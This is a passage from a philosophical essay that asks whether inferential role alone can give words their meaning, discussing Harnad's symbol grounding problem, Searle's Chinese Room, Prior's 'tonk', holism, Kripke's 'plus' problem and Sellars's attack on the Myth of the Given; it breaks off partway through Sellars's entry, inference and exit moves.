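# Can inferential role alone give words their meaning? The symbol grounding problem and the inferentialist reply

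## The symbol grounding problem and the question it raises

An English speaker who hears "that is a tree" can infer that the thing is a plant, that it has roots, that it is or once was alive, and that it is not a lamp post. Someone who learns that the thing is an oak may also conclude that it is a tree. Philosophers call this pattern, what supports applying a word and what follows from applying it, the word's inferential role. The word "tree" also refers to actual trees, which is a separate fact about it, and whether "that is a tree" is true depends on the particular object being discussed. These inferences do not obviously explain how the word relates to objects, since each inference only leads from one sentence to another.

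The symbol grounding problem is the question of how words and other symbols come to have meaning for the system that uses them, not only for people who interpret the system from outside. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its standard statement in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), with computers in mind, but it also applies to people. A child's word "tree" is physically a sound or a pattern of brain activity, and something has to make it a word for trees. According to inferentialism, a family of theories, the word's inferential role does this, but it is disputed whether inferential role could do so alone.

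### Meaning, reference and understanding

Two expressions can share a referent and differ in meaning. In a later article, also called *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (2003) uses the example of Tony Blair, then the British prime minister. "Tony Blair", "the UK's current prime minister" and a description of him as his wife's husband all picked out the same person but differed in meaning. Perhaps, then, a meaning is a rule for finding the referent. The words "the UK's current prime minister" make the rule plain, but applying it requires knowing what "UK" and "prime minister" mean, so a speaker must eventually be able to pick something out without the help of more words.

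Understanding is also distinct from meaning, because it belongs to whoever uses the words. A printed page about trees has meaning but understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this distinction separates two famous arguments. The philosopher John Searle asked whether a computer could understand, while Harnad asked in 1990 whether its symbols could be meaningful, which one can ask without deciding whether the computer understands anything.

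The request for a theory of meaning is also ambiguous. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) separates two projects called "semantics". Linguistic semantics deals with what particular expressions mean and how they combine, for instance how the meaning of "John hopes angels exist" depends on that of "angels exist". Metaphysical semantics deals with what it is about a person that gives their words any meaning. Someone could complete the linguistic project for English and have no view on the metaphysical one, just as a good dictionary entry for "tree" gives the word's meaning without explaining why those four letters mean that, or anything at all. Grounding and inferentialism both belong to the metaphysical project.

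### Symbols and their shapes

In 1990, Harnad criticized the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules, as a computer program does. To assess it, he needed a precise sense of "symbol", so he assembled a definition of a symbol system from the literature on computation. A symbol system has a stock of physical marks, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, whose shapes don't resemble what they stand for. Some marks are simple and others are strings of simple ones. Explicit rules, themselves written in marks, determine how to combine and recombine marks based only on their shapes. It must also be possible to interpret the whole system consistently, with marks standing for objects and strings describing states of affairs.

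This excludes systems that behave in accordance with a rule without following one. People can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the thermostat contains no such rule, so it is not a symbol system in Harnad's sense.

Arithmetic is the easiest example. A child who adds 27 and 15 in columns writes a 2 under the 7 and the 5, carries a 1, and gets 4 in the next column. At each step, the shapes already written determine which shape to write next. Someone who had never heard of numbers could do this by following a table, and a desk calculator does it without reading a table. People use the procedure because it reliably gives correct answers, such as 42 here. But no step uses the fact that "2" stands for two, and ten other shapes would work just as well as the digits.

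Rules of this kind therefore seem to leave meaning to the interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that logicians lay down the marks and rules first and interpret them afterwards, and that they need a separate proof to know that the rules lead from truths only to truths. Harnad calls meaning that depends on an interpreter "parasitic", as when the words in a book mean something because of what goes on in readers' heads. The more usual term is derived meaning, in contrast to the intrinsic or original meaning that a thought has whether or not anybody interprets it.

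Daniel Dennett rejected the contrast between original and derived meaning, arguing that all meaning is derived, including that of human thoughts. On his view, attributing a belief to an animal, another person or oneself is a useful way of predicting behaviour, and there is no further, original kind of meaning for a machine to lack. This would dissolve the problem as Harnad posed it, but we would still need to explain why some attributions predict behaviour so much better than others, and why the successful ones for the word "tree" mention trees.

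### The Chinese Room

Ten years before Harnad's paper, *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) presented a closely related difficulty as a story. Searle was writing about programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple events in restaurants. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, readers infer that he did not, and a program of Schank's kind would also answer no. Some enthusiasts held that the program literally understood the story.

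Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first, and then a third with further rules for handing back certain symbols in response to others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the English rules the program. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to anyone outside, his answers in the two languages look equally good. Yet he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. Since a computer running the program does only what he does with the Chinese, Searle concludes that it understands nothing either. He accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains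 as machines that do, but he claims that running a program is never enough by itself, whatever the program.

Most critics grant that the man in the room does not understand Chinese. According to the systems reply, he is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols does the understanding. Block notes that inferentialism supports this reply, because it places meaning in the relations among the parts of a mind and not in the part that shuffles the symbols.

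Searle's answer is to let the man memorise everything and do the work in his head. No part of the system is now outside him, and he still has no idea that any of the symbols refers to hamburgers. All he knows is that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". This answer assumes that a person must understand whatever some part of the person understands, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several reasons to doubt that. Jack Copeland observed that modules in the brain solve the equations for catching a cricket ball, though plenty of people who catch cricket balls could not solve them. David Cole asked what would happen if people outside asked, in Chinese, about height or breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's, which suggests that if anyone in there understands Chinese, it is somebody other than Searle. Still, defenders of the system have offered little evidence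 that it understands apart from its good answers, and the story was meant to put that evidence in doubt. The story alone does not establish either side's conclusion. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, draws a more modest conclusion that seems right: Searle has set the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the component that handles its symbols does not.

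Defenders of the robot reply concede more to Searle. They accept that a computer shut in a room could not understand, and propose putting it in a robot with a television camera and limbs. Searle first responds that this abandons the thesis he was attacking, since it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagines the room inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes as before. Jerry Fodor replied that a man passing notes is the wrong sort of causal link between a symbol and the world, but that it doesn't follow that every causal link is wrong. This is valid, though it leaves open which links are the right ones. Searle himself looked to biology. He thought that brains produce understanding through their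 specific causal powers, and that whether other materials could do the same was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could run on something other than chlorophyll.

Searle later restated the argument as three premises: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone does not suffice for content. Critics have attacked the inference from these premises to a conclusion about actual computers. A program does nothing until it runs on a computer, which is a physical object in which voltages cause other voltages. David Chalmers parodied the inference by arguing that recipes are purely formal, form does not suffice for crumbliness, and therefore nobody can make a crumbly cake by carrying out a recipe. The parody seriously weakens the inference, but it does not identify the causes that would supply meaning. Critics disagree about those causes, with some looking to the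 connections among a system's internal states and others to its connections with things outside it.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad treated the Chinese Room as one example of the grounding problem and added another, which has two versions. In the first, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word yields a string of characters, and looking those up yields more. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round but considers the task difficult, not impossible, because cryptologists have done something very similar with ancient languages and secret codes. They get the meanings from their first language and their knowledge of the world. For example, a decipherer can guess that a text will contain numerals and words for family members, then search for characters whose pattern of use would fit.

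A learner with no first language would instead have to acquire Chinese from the dictionary alone. There would be no known meanings to try against the patterns, so each entry would only link unfamiliar shapes to other unfamiliar shapes. Harnad thinks this version of the task is impossible, and it is the one that matches the situation of a purely symbolic model of the mind. Searle in his room is much better placed. As Müller remarks in an earlier paper, *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2009), Searle understands the instructions, wants to learn Chinese, and knows that it is a language with symbols that refer to things in a world he already knows.

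Harnad does not prove the impossibility, and Coelho Mollo and Millière fairly describe the case as an intuition pump. It is a good one, but there are two reasons for caution. First, it concerns what a learner could find out, whereas the question about "tree" is what makes it have a meaning. A web of relations might conceivably fix meanings that no learner could extract from it. Second, a dictionary records only a small part of each word's inferential role, so an inferentialist can agree that the learner would fail and blame the dictionary's limits. Harnad's worry still holds in a more general form, because adding more relations among symbols only connects symbols to other symbols.

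Fodor and others had proposed solving the problem by connecting the symbols to the world "in the right way". Harnad objected that this trivialises the difficulty, since explaining how a system picks out trees from everything else that reaches its senses is nearly the whole problem of cognition. He did think the problem could be solved, through categories that a system learns from its senses, and he raised it only for symbolic systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a parallel problem arises for language models, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. Introductions to the field still cover the problem, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) presents text itself as ungrounded.

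### Performing well and meaning something

In 2008 the AI researcher Luc Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved. The solution used robots with bodies, sensors and motors. By communicating with one another, the robots built up networks of words, concepts and objects without human help once an experiment had started. Philosophers were not persuaded, and Müller describes the resulting standoff, in which philosophers tell engineers they will fail because the problem is unsolved, and engineers answer that they are doing fine.

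They can both be right, because there are two problems. The engineering problem is to build a system that does what meaning enables people to do, such as name things correctly, follow instructions and tell others where the food is. Müller calls this the easy problem and thinks it is the only urgent one. The philosophical problem is to explain what makes the system's symbols mean anything. Müller's doubt about Steels's robots shows how the first problem can be solved without solving the second. The robots communicate successfully, but by a standard that the experimenters chose, and a model of meaning need not produce meaning, just as a model of lactation produces no milk. To use a word meaningfully, one must also be able to use it wrongly, so an account of meaning has to explain where the difference between right and wrong use comes from. Having goals is not enough to create that difference,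 since plants have goals in Müller's sense but no semantics.

Müller also includes conscious experience in the philosophical problem, and suspects that this may make the problem ill-formed. Harnad, too, allowed in 2003 that a robot might live among people for a lifetime, indistinguishable from them, without being conscious. But one can ask the narrower, still difficult question of what makes "tree" refer to trees without asking what it feels like to understand the word.

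Good performance does make it harder for philosophers to deny that machines understand language. As late as 2001, Robert Damper could dismiss the Chinese Room argument because a program able to converse like a native speaker was science fiction, but language models have since removed that objection. If machines come to use language as well as people do in every context, and philosophers still deny that these machines "really" understand it, real understanding begins to seem undetectable and to make no difference. This complaint applies less to reference, because reference affects which things a sentence is about, and so whether the sentence is true.

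There are three main answers to the question of what makes "tree" a word for trees. The first is that a word means tree if it stands in the right inferential relations to enough other words, and that its reference comes with its meaning. The second is that inferential role is enough once it includes perception and action, so that the role of "tree" covers the step from seeing a tree to "that is a tree" and the step from accepting that sentence to walking round the trunk. The third is that inferential role, however broadly defined, leaves open what the word refers to, and that something else must fix the reference, such as the causal history of the word's use or the biological function of the states behind it.

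## How a pattern of inferences can give a word its meaning

Inferentialism is most convincing for the word "and". The word has no referent to point at, and nothing in the environment regularly prompts people to say it, so it is hard to explain its meaning by tying it to things outside language. But its inferential role can be stated in three lines. In 1934, the logician Gerhard Gentzen worked out how to write such roles as rules. Introduction rules state what is enough to assert a sentence containing the word, and elimination rules state what follows from that sentence.

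### "And" and "tonk"

With A and B standing for any two sentences, the rules for "and" are:

- Introduction: from A together with B, infer "A and B".
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A.
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer B.

Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, point out that these rules settle when an "and" sentence is true, as long as they never lead from truth to falsehood. If A and B are both true, the introduction rule leads from them to "A and B", so that is true as well. If "A and B" is true, the elimination rules lead to A and to B, so both are true. "A and B" is therefore true exactly when A and B are both true, which is what logic textbooks give as the meaning of "and". Someone who reasons by these rules understands "and", and it is hard to think of anything about the word that a further theory would need to explain.

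The proof starts from sentences A and B that are already true or false. The rules explain how the truth of "the tree is an oak and the tree is dead" depends on the truth of its halves, but they don't make either half a sentence about a tree.

In 1960 Arthur Prior tried to show that rules cannot create meaning even for connectives. He invented one called "tonk", with an introduction rule like that of "or" and an elimination rule like that of "and":

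- Introduction: from A, infer "A tonk B".
- Elimination: from "A tonk B", infer B.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* applies the rules for "tonk" to "grass is green". The introduction rule lets us infer "grass is green tonk grass is not green", and the elimination rule then lets us infer "grass is not green". Any sentence could replace "grass is not green", so a speaker who adopted "tonk" could infer anything from anything. (This follows only if inferences can be chained together, as Romero Rodríguez notes, but people ordinarily assume they can.) The example suggests that we need to know what a connective means before we can tell which rules are right for it. If so, the rules cannot be the source of its meaning.

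Inferentialists answered that the two rules for "tonk" do not fit each other. Nuel Belnap proposed in 1962 that a new word must not let people prove any sentence in the old vocabulary that they could not prove without it. A related requirement, which Michael Dummett named harmony, is that the elimination rules should yield exactly what the introduction rules require. If someone infers "A and B" from A and B, and then infers A, they gain nothing, because they already had A. But introducing "tonk" and then eliminating it leads from A to B, which could not be inferred from A directly, so the elimination rule is too strong. A rule can also be too weak. If "and" had only the elimination rule that yields A, nobody could take "A and B" apart and put it together again, because they could not recover B.

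This is a good answer to Prior. One can check two rules for harmony without knowing what the connective means, so the requirement doesn't covertly rely on that meaning. But it creates a problem for classical logic, because the classical rule that takes "it is not the case that A is not true" to A goes beyond what the usual introduction rule for "not" supports. Dummett and others gave up the classical rule for this reason. Murzi and Steinberger reply that classical logic also meets the requirement if one writes separate rules for asserting and for denying a sentence.

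Outside logic, the ban on new conclusions would be absurd. The word "copper" is useful because it lets people infer from how a metal looks the temperature at which it melts. Dummett's example of a bad word is "Boche", an old term of abuse whose users infer "he is cruel" from "he is German". The word is bad because the conclusion doesn't follow, not because it is new. The philosopher Timothy Williamson noticed that the example also causes trouble for inferentialists, since most people who know the word understand it perfectly well but would never make that inference.

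### Words that people learn together

In Harnad's dictionary, every definition led to more words that the learner did not know. Physics students face a similar problem with "force" and "mass". A force is what accelerates a mass, and mass is what resists a force. Block observes that no definition in terms the students already understand would break this circle. They learn what "force", "mass", "momentum" and "kinetic energy" mean together, by solving problems with them. Modern chemists who want to understand the eighteenth-century theory of phlogiston have to learn its vocabulary the same way.

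Circular definitions can work, because several sentences together can determine what none of them determines alone. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 4 determines x, but together they make x 7 and y 3. As Block explains in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, David Lewis suggested defining scientific terms in this way, each by its role in the whole theory. If people can learn a word by learning to use it, then an argument of Jerry Fodor's also fails. He once reasoned that learning a word requires learning its definition, that few words have definitions that are more than translations, and that people must therefore be born with concepts such as zipper.

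But the equations have a solution only because 10 and 4 are known numbers. Physics also relies on things already known. A student who sees a spring push two carts apart, and finds that one accelerates half as much as the other, can conclude that it has twice the mass. The student measures the accelerations with a ruler and a clock, and understood "distance" and "time" before the course began. So "force" and "mass" get their meanings as a group, but the group is connected to words outside it. An inferentialist who wants to treat the whole of language this way has no words left outside the group, which is one reason David Chalmers's two-tiered theory exempts a few basic concepts.

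### A role for "tree"

The same format of grounds and consequences works for "tree". This is a small part of its role, with a first guess about which inferences belong to its meaning:

| From | To | Plausible status |
|---|---|---|
| "It is an oak" | "It is a tree" | Part of the meaning |
| "It is a tree" | "It is a plant" | Part of the meaning |
| "It is a tree" | "It is not a lamp post" | Part of the meaning |
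| "It is a tree" | "It has a trunk" | Borderline, since a seedling hardly has one |
| "It is a tree" | "It would burn if it dried out" | A belief about trees, backed by a law of nature |
| "It is a tree" | "It grew by taking in carbon dioxide" | A belief backed by a law, which many speakers don't hold |
| "It is a tree on this street" | "It is a lime" | A belief that happens to be true |
| "It is a tree" | "It is worth preserving" | An opinion |

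In extreme cases, most English speakers would probably agree on whether an inference is good because of meaning or because of the facts, but it is hard to say how they tell. W. V. Quine asked what difference in people's use of words separates the two kinds. He considered several candidates, such as that people would never give up the first kind whatever they discovered, and rejected them all. Many philosophers have since doubted that any inferences are analytic, that is, good because of meaning alone.

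Wilfrid Sellars held that an inference is part of a concept if it holds up in imagined cases, a view Brandom (2007) defends in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*. Suppose all the coins in someone's pocket are copper. If another coin were copper, it would melt at 1083.4°C, so the inference from copper to that melting point is part of the concept. The inference from being in the pocket to being copper is not, because a nickel coin in the pocket wouldn't become copper. By this test, "it is a lime" is not part of the role of "tree", because an oak planted on the street would still be an oak. The inferences about burning and carbon dioxide are part of that role. Brandom accepts that whenever scientists discover a law, they therefore change their concepts along with their beliefs.

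Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, find this intolerable. One of Sellars's examples was the inference from lightning now to thunder soon. They object that thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, not because of any rule of language. They add that people don't know most such laws. If having a concept required mastering all the inferences these laws support, they write, "only God has any concepts".

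Limiting a word's role to a short list of analytic inferences does not work either, for a reason Block (1993) gives in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*. Cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. If we ignore the words themselves, the two patterns of inference are the same. Adding "cats are feline" helps only if another inference separates "feline" from "canine". "Tree" and "shrub" have the same problem, since both are plants and nothing is both. Any list that told them apart would include a good deal of botany that not every speaker knows. Block mentions two alternatives, which are to count every inference or to extend a word's role beyond the speaker's head to include the world.

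### What people infer and what they ought to infer

Suppose Ana looks across a field and says "that is a tree". Inferentialists agree that her sentence gets its meaning from its inferential role, but they disagree about what kind of fact this role is.

On a dispositional theory, the pattern of inferences is a fact about what Ana does and would do. She tends to go from "that is a tree" to "that is a plant". If someone told her it was an oak, she would say it was a tree, and if she walked over and found painted steel, she would take back "that is a tree". In principle, a psychologist could list these tendencies without using words such as "means" or "refers". The theory is attractive because, if it works, it explains meaning without assuming any.

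Brandom's theory is normative. He describes what Ana has made herself responsible for, in three steps:

- Commitment: by asserting "that is a tree", Ana commits herself to "that is a plant". She has this commitment even if the thought never crosses her mind, much as people who sign a contract take on the clauses they skipped.
- Entitlement: Ben may ask how she knows. If Ana answers "it's an oak", and she is entitled to say that, her entitlement carries over to "that is a tree".
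- Incompatibility: two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. If Ana adds that the thing is a lamp post, she cannot be entitled to both claims, and Ben can demand that she drop one.

Ben keeps score of what Ana has committed herself to and what she is entitled to, and she does the same for him. A parrot that squawked "tree" at every tree would detect trees reliably, but it would have no commitments and could give no reasons, so Brandom concludes that it lacks the concept. He also thinks that inferences between sentences are enough to give meaning only to logical words and perhaps some mathematical ones, so for "tree" he adds entry and exit moves.

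Incompatibility helps with a problem for earlier theories of this kind. Whenever Ana is entitled to say "that is a tree", she is also entitled to say "I am now entitled to say that that is a tree". A theory based only on the grounds for assertion would give the two sentences the same meaning. But the sentences are incompatible with different claims. There could have been trees if no thinking creature had ever evolved, but nobody would have been entitled to say anything. Brandom uses this difference to separate what is true from what somebody has good reason to say.

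Dispositional theories have more trouble with experts who reject an inference that everyone else accepts. Vann McGee, a leading authority on conditionals, argued that inferring B from "if A then B" and A fails for some sentences that contain one "if" inside another. If understanding "if" means being ready to make this inference, then McGee doesn't understand "if", which is hard to believe. Paul Boghossian replies that McGee understands the word but means something different by it. Murzi and Steinberger think this is reasonable for experts, who help to set the standards for everyone else, while ordinary speakers can take their meaning from the experts they defer to. But this implies that McGee and his critics don't disagree about logic and only use "if" differently. A normative theorist can say more simply that McGee speaks English, and that the rules of English commit him to the inference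 whatever he thinks of it.

The normative theory's weakness is its starting point. Ben has to treat Ana as responsible for a claim and demand reasons from her, and it is hard to describe him doing this without crediting him with thoughts about something. Anyone who hoped to learn how symbols come to be about things in the first place will be disappointed. Brandom would probably reply that he never offered to explain this. He rejects the view that expressions could first have inferential roles and acquire reference afterwards. "There is no inference without reference", he writes, and he claims that one can explain what reference is in terms of inference. This is more modest than the slogan that inferential role gives words their meaning, and it doesn't answer Harnad's question about a system that starts with bare shapes.

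### Sharing a meaning

Brandom holds that all of a word's inferences count toward its meaning. What follows from a sentence depends on what else a person believes, so he sees no way to assign meanings to sentences one at a time. This view, called holism, has strange consequences. Suppose Ana infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake", and Ben does not. They then mean different things by the words, so when Ben denies that rattling snakes are dangerous, he isn't denying what Ana believes. Ana can't change her mind about the sentence either, because its meaning changes when she rejects it. And since any two people disagree about something connected with snakes, no two people mean the same thing by "snake".

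Inferentialists avoid this problem if they hold that only some inferences count towards a word's meaning. Their critics reply that all inferences must count, because nobody can draw a principled line between those that do and those that don't. Block answers that nobody can draw a principled line between bald men and others either, and it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. His answer defeats the argument as it stands, but it doesn't identify the inferences that clearly count. Lewis suggested a looser requirement. If three inferences are closely connected with "if", then a word means "if" when it supports any two of them, so two people can both mean "if" even when each rejects an inference the other accepts.

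Holists can also settle for similar meanings. Brandom's example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who believed that electrons orbit the nucleus. Modern physicists reject the orbits but agree with him that electrons have negative charge. Fodor objected that this overlap is an illusion. If "electron" meant something different to Rutherford, then so did "charge", and the two sides have no inference in common. Brandom replies that they still share the sounds and the occasions for using them. Rutherford would have applied "electron" to a bolt of lightning, as physicists do now, and he too would have avoided touching a bare wire if told that it carried a high-voltage current. The reply is a good one, but it relies on lightning and wires, which are not sentences. Holists must also say how similar two roles have to be, and Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are.

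Brandom's more ambitious reply is that understanding doesn't require a shared meaning in each head. Suppose Ana points at an animal, says it is a deer and raises her rifle. Ben can see that it is a horse. He understands her if he can work out both what she will do, given her beliefs, and what will happen, given his own. Brandom compares this to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who do one dance together although each takes different steps. Ben's reasoning works only if he and Ana are talking about the same animal. Two-factor theories make this reliance on reference explicit. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block 1986) advocates such a theory, in which inferential role accounts for how people think and behave, and a separate factor determines what they are thinking about.

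Brandom's last reply is that speakers share norms even when their beliefs differ. Two people who say "this is copper" may believe very different things about copper, but the same norm binds them both, whether or not they know it, because what each says is true only if the thing melts at 1083.4°C. Fodor and Lepore answer that people who disagree about what follows from a word also disagree about its norms, so Brandom still has to say which norms count, just as he had to say which inferences count. Brandom can say that the norm depends on what really follows from a thing's being copper, whatever anyone believes. But the melting point of copper is relevant to the word only if the word already refers to copper and not to some other reddish metal, so this theory of shared meaning assumes the relation between word and thing that Harnad wanted explained.

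### Rattling snakes

People understand sentences that nobody has ever said before. The usual explanation is compositionality, the idea that a sentence's meaning depends only on the meanings of its words and how they fit together. Fodor and Lepore argue that inferential roles are not compositional. Their example was brown cows, but Block restates the argument with rattling snakes. Most snakes are harmless, and so are most things that rattle. A person could know everything that follows from "this is a snake" and everything that follows from "this is rattling", and still not know that rattling snakes are dangerous. If the inference to "this is dangerous" is part of the meaning of "rattling snake", then that meaning does not come from the meanings of "rattling" and "snake". An inferentialist could exclude this inference by counting only analytic inferences, but not if Quine was right to doubt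 that there are any. It therefore seems that we must give up inferentialism, compositionality or Quine's doubts.

Block's reply in 1993 was that the argument leaves something out of the role of "snake". Anyone who thinks that rattling snakes are dangerous also infers "this is dangerous if it is rattling" from "this is a snake". If every inference counts, this one does too, and the role of "snake" already contains what the role of "rattling snake" needs. Block shows how to make this exact:

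- The role of a sentence is a pair of sets, one containing the inferences that lead to the sentence and the other containing the inferences that lead from it.
- The role of a word is the set of all such pairs for the sentences in which the word occurs.

We find the role of "water floats ships" by looking through the role of "water" for that sentence's pair. The roles of the words therefore determine the role of every sentence, as compositionality requires. Block calls this hyper-compositionality, because the meaning of each word carries information about the whole language.

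Block's construction technically meets the requirement, but only by storing each sentence's meaning in advance. A child who hears "the purple snake is under the piano" for the first time has not stored a pair of sets for it. Block accepts this. His construction satisfies the formal demand that a function from word meanings to sentence meanings exists, but he leaves the question of how people represent and combine words to psychologists. He thinks other theories of meaning also need a supplement to answer that question.

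Brandom tries to explain how new sentences get their inferential roles. He starts with sentences that people already use and compares what happens when one word replaces another. Two words have the same role if swapping them never turns a good inference into a bad one. Once the words are sorted this way, a theorist can combine them into sentences that nobody has used and work out many of the inferences those sentences support. The method doesn't capture some inferences. An apple that is both ripe and a McIntosh is red, although neither "it is ripe" nor "it is a McIntosh" supports "it is red" without the other. Brandom says that language isn't compositional in this respect, and that theorists shouldn't demand more of it. This seems right. People understand "rattling snake" before they find out whether rattling snakes are dangerous, so a theory of understanding doesn't need to derive the danger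 from the words. But then what people grasp when they first understand a phrase is less than its full inferential role, and a holist who treats the two as the same has given the wrong account of understanding.

### Getting "plus" wrong

Saul Kripke raised a different difficulty in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. In Block's version of the example, Ana has done many sums but has never added 57 and 65. Another function agrees with addition everywhere except that it gives 5 for these two numbers, so all of Ana's past answers fit both functions. If she now answers 122, she is right if she means addition by "+" and wrong if she means the other function. Something other than her past use of the sign must make it true that she means addition.

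Dispositional theorists point out that Ana would say 122 if asked, and that this was already true yesterday. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Ana tends to forget to carry when she is tired, and would then answer 112. If her dispositions fixed what she means, "+" would stand for a function whose value here is 112, and her answer would be correct. She could never get a sum wrong, because any answer she was inclined to give would be right.

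One could count only the answers that Ana would stand by after checking. But Block reports the worry that two people might give all the same answers and make all the same corrections, yet still mean different functions. One could also idealise, as physicists do when they ignore friction to state the laws of free fall. But a physicist can say what friction is without mentioning those laws, while it is difficult to say which of Ana's dispositions should be ignored without first deciding that she means addition.

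Many philosophers take this as an argument for the normative theory. If we describe Ana's use of "+" from the start in terms of what she ought to say, there is no gap between what she would say and what she should say. But then something has to establish that she ought to say 122. If her community's practice establishes this, the problem returns, because whole communities make mistakes too. Most people are prone to the gambler's fallacy and expect a coin to land tails after a run of heads, but that doesn't make the inference correct. Paul Horwich and others reject an earlier step in Kripke's argument, denying that meaning is normative in itself. On their view, people ought to call only trees "trees" because it is good to say what is true, and this "ought" does not help give the word its meaning.

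Kripke's problem arises for any theory that explains meaning in terms of natural facts, not only for inferentialism. Any such theory has to explain why "dog" doesn't refer to a coyote that someone mistakes for a dog. Inferentialists must account for mistaken inferences as well as mistaken applications. If Ana sees a plastic tree at dusk and says "that is a tree", she infers that it is a plant and has roots, just as she would if the tree were real. Her sentence is false because "tree" refers only to trees, but the inferences she makes that evening don't distinguish trees from things that look like trees in poor light.

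## Perception and action as parts of inferential role

Ana says "that is a tree" at dusk because of what she sees, not because she inferred it from another sentence. If she walks over and feels plastic, she takes it back because of what she touches. So inferences between sentences are only part of how people use the word. Some inferentialists accept this and count perception and action as parts of a word's inferential role. They reply to Harnad that contact with trees helps give "tree" its meaning, but only because people reason from what they perceive and act on what they conclude. A causal link between trees and the sound "tree" would not be enough, they say. This reply grew out of an attack on an older, simpler theory that words get their meaning directly from experience.

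### Sense data

Looking at a plastic tree in poor light can be just like looking at a real one. Many philosophers in the early twentieth century concluded that a person is directly aware of the same sort of thing in both cases, such as a green patch above a brown one. They called these sense data. A person could be wrong about the tree but apparently not about the patches, so sense data looked like a safe foundation for knowledge. Sense data could also be the basis for a theory of meaning, in which people attach "green" to the green patches they are acquainted with and define words such as "tree" using words like "green". If this worked, it would solve the grounding problem, because chains of definitions would end in experiences rather than in more words. Acquaintance still has a place in Chalmers's two-tiered theory.

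In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars attacked this theory as one form of what he called the Myth of the Given. He agreed that people often see that something is so without inferring it, but he denied that experience could give this kind of knowledge to someone who had not yet learned anything.

He began with the difference between things and facts. According to the theory, what people sense is a thing, such as a green patch. What they know is a fact, such as that the patch is green. "The patch is green" can justify "the patch is not red", but a patch can't justify anything, any more than a tree can. A defender of sense data might answer that to sense a green patch just is to know that it is green. Sellars replied that these philosophers also wanted to hold two other claims, and that the three are inconsistent:

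- A: Someone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- B: Nobody has to learn how to sense a red patch.
- C: People have to learn how to know that a thing is of some kind, for instance that it is red.

If A and B are true, a newborn baby who senses a red patch already knows that it is red, which contradicts C. Giving up B would make sense data unlike itches and afterimages, which nobody learns to have. Giving up C would mean that people can classify things from birth. Sellars gave up A. He thought that a baby can have a sensation of a red triangle without seeing that anything is red or triangular, because the sensation is an effect on the baby and not knowledge.

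This argument doesn't refute someone who is willing to give up C. Sellars objects only that giving up C would go against the empiricist tradition. That would hardly trouble Fodor, who thought people are born with many concepts. The argument does work against the view that children acquire the concept of red by attending to their red sensations, because that view requires C.

Sellars held that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair". He rejected the idea that a child learns "red" by noticing what a cherry, a brick and a fire engine have in common. These objects have many things in common, so the child would have to notice that they are alike in colour. A child who can do that already classifies things by colour, and the word only adds a label. Sellars thought philosophers overlook this problem because they imagine the child as someone like themselves in a strange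 forest on a dark night, who has the right categories but can't make things out. In his view, training connects the word "red" with red physical objects, not with private patches, and can do so before the child notices that the objects are alike.

Taken literally, Sellars's claim is hard to believe, because infants and animals sort things by colour without any language. Sellars could accept that they do. A creature that responds in the same way to all red things is not yet judging that they are red, where a judgment is something that could be mistaken or that the creature could have reasons for. His claim therefore depends on his account of what a judgment adds to the response.

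### Observation reports

Someone who looks at a leaf and says "this is green" is reporting an observation. Sellars concluded that such a report must start as a trained response, a tendency people acquire to say "this is green" when they look at green things in normal light. He argued that a rule to call green things "green" can't explain why the report is trustworthy. People can't follow that rule, as opposed to merely behaving in accordance with it, unless they already take the leaf to be green, so the rule presupposes the awareness it was meant to explain.

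A thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings, but it doesn't know how warm the room is. Sellars therefore added two conditions. A report that something is green expresses knowledge only if other people could infer from it that something green is present, and only if the speaker knows that such reports are reliable in standard conditions. So to know by observation that a leaf is green, a person must also know some general facts about people, light and colour.

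This seems to make learning impossible, because a child could only find out that colour reports are reliable by observing that they had been right in the past, and each of those observations would require earlier knowledge of the same kind. Sellars answers that the early reports did not have to be knowledge when the child made them. An adult, Jones, can remember saying "green" in front of green things and now use those occasions as evidence, although at the time he only had the habit of making the right noise. For Sellars, to call a state knowledge is to place it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

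His second condition is probably too strict. A four-year-old can see that a leaf is green without having any opinion about whether colour reports are reliable. The theory of meaning needs only a weaker condition, that a report makes a claim if people can give it as a reason for other claims and can give reasons against it.

### Entry, inference and exit

In 1954, Sellars had compared speaking a language to playing a game with three kinds of move. With "tree" they look like this:

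- Entry: Ana looks across the field at an oak and comes to believe "that is a tree". She starts from the oak and not from another sentence.
- Inference: from "that is a tree" and "it is on the path", she concludes "the path is blocked".
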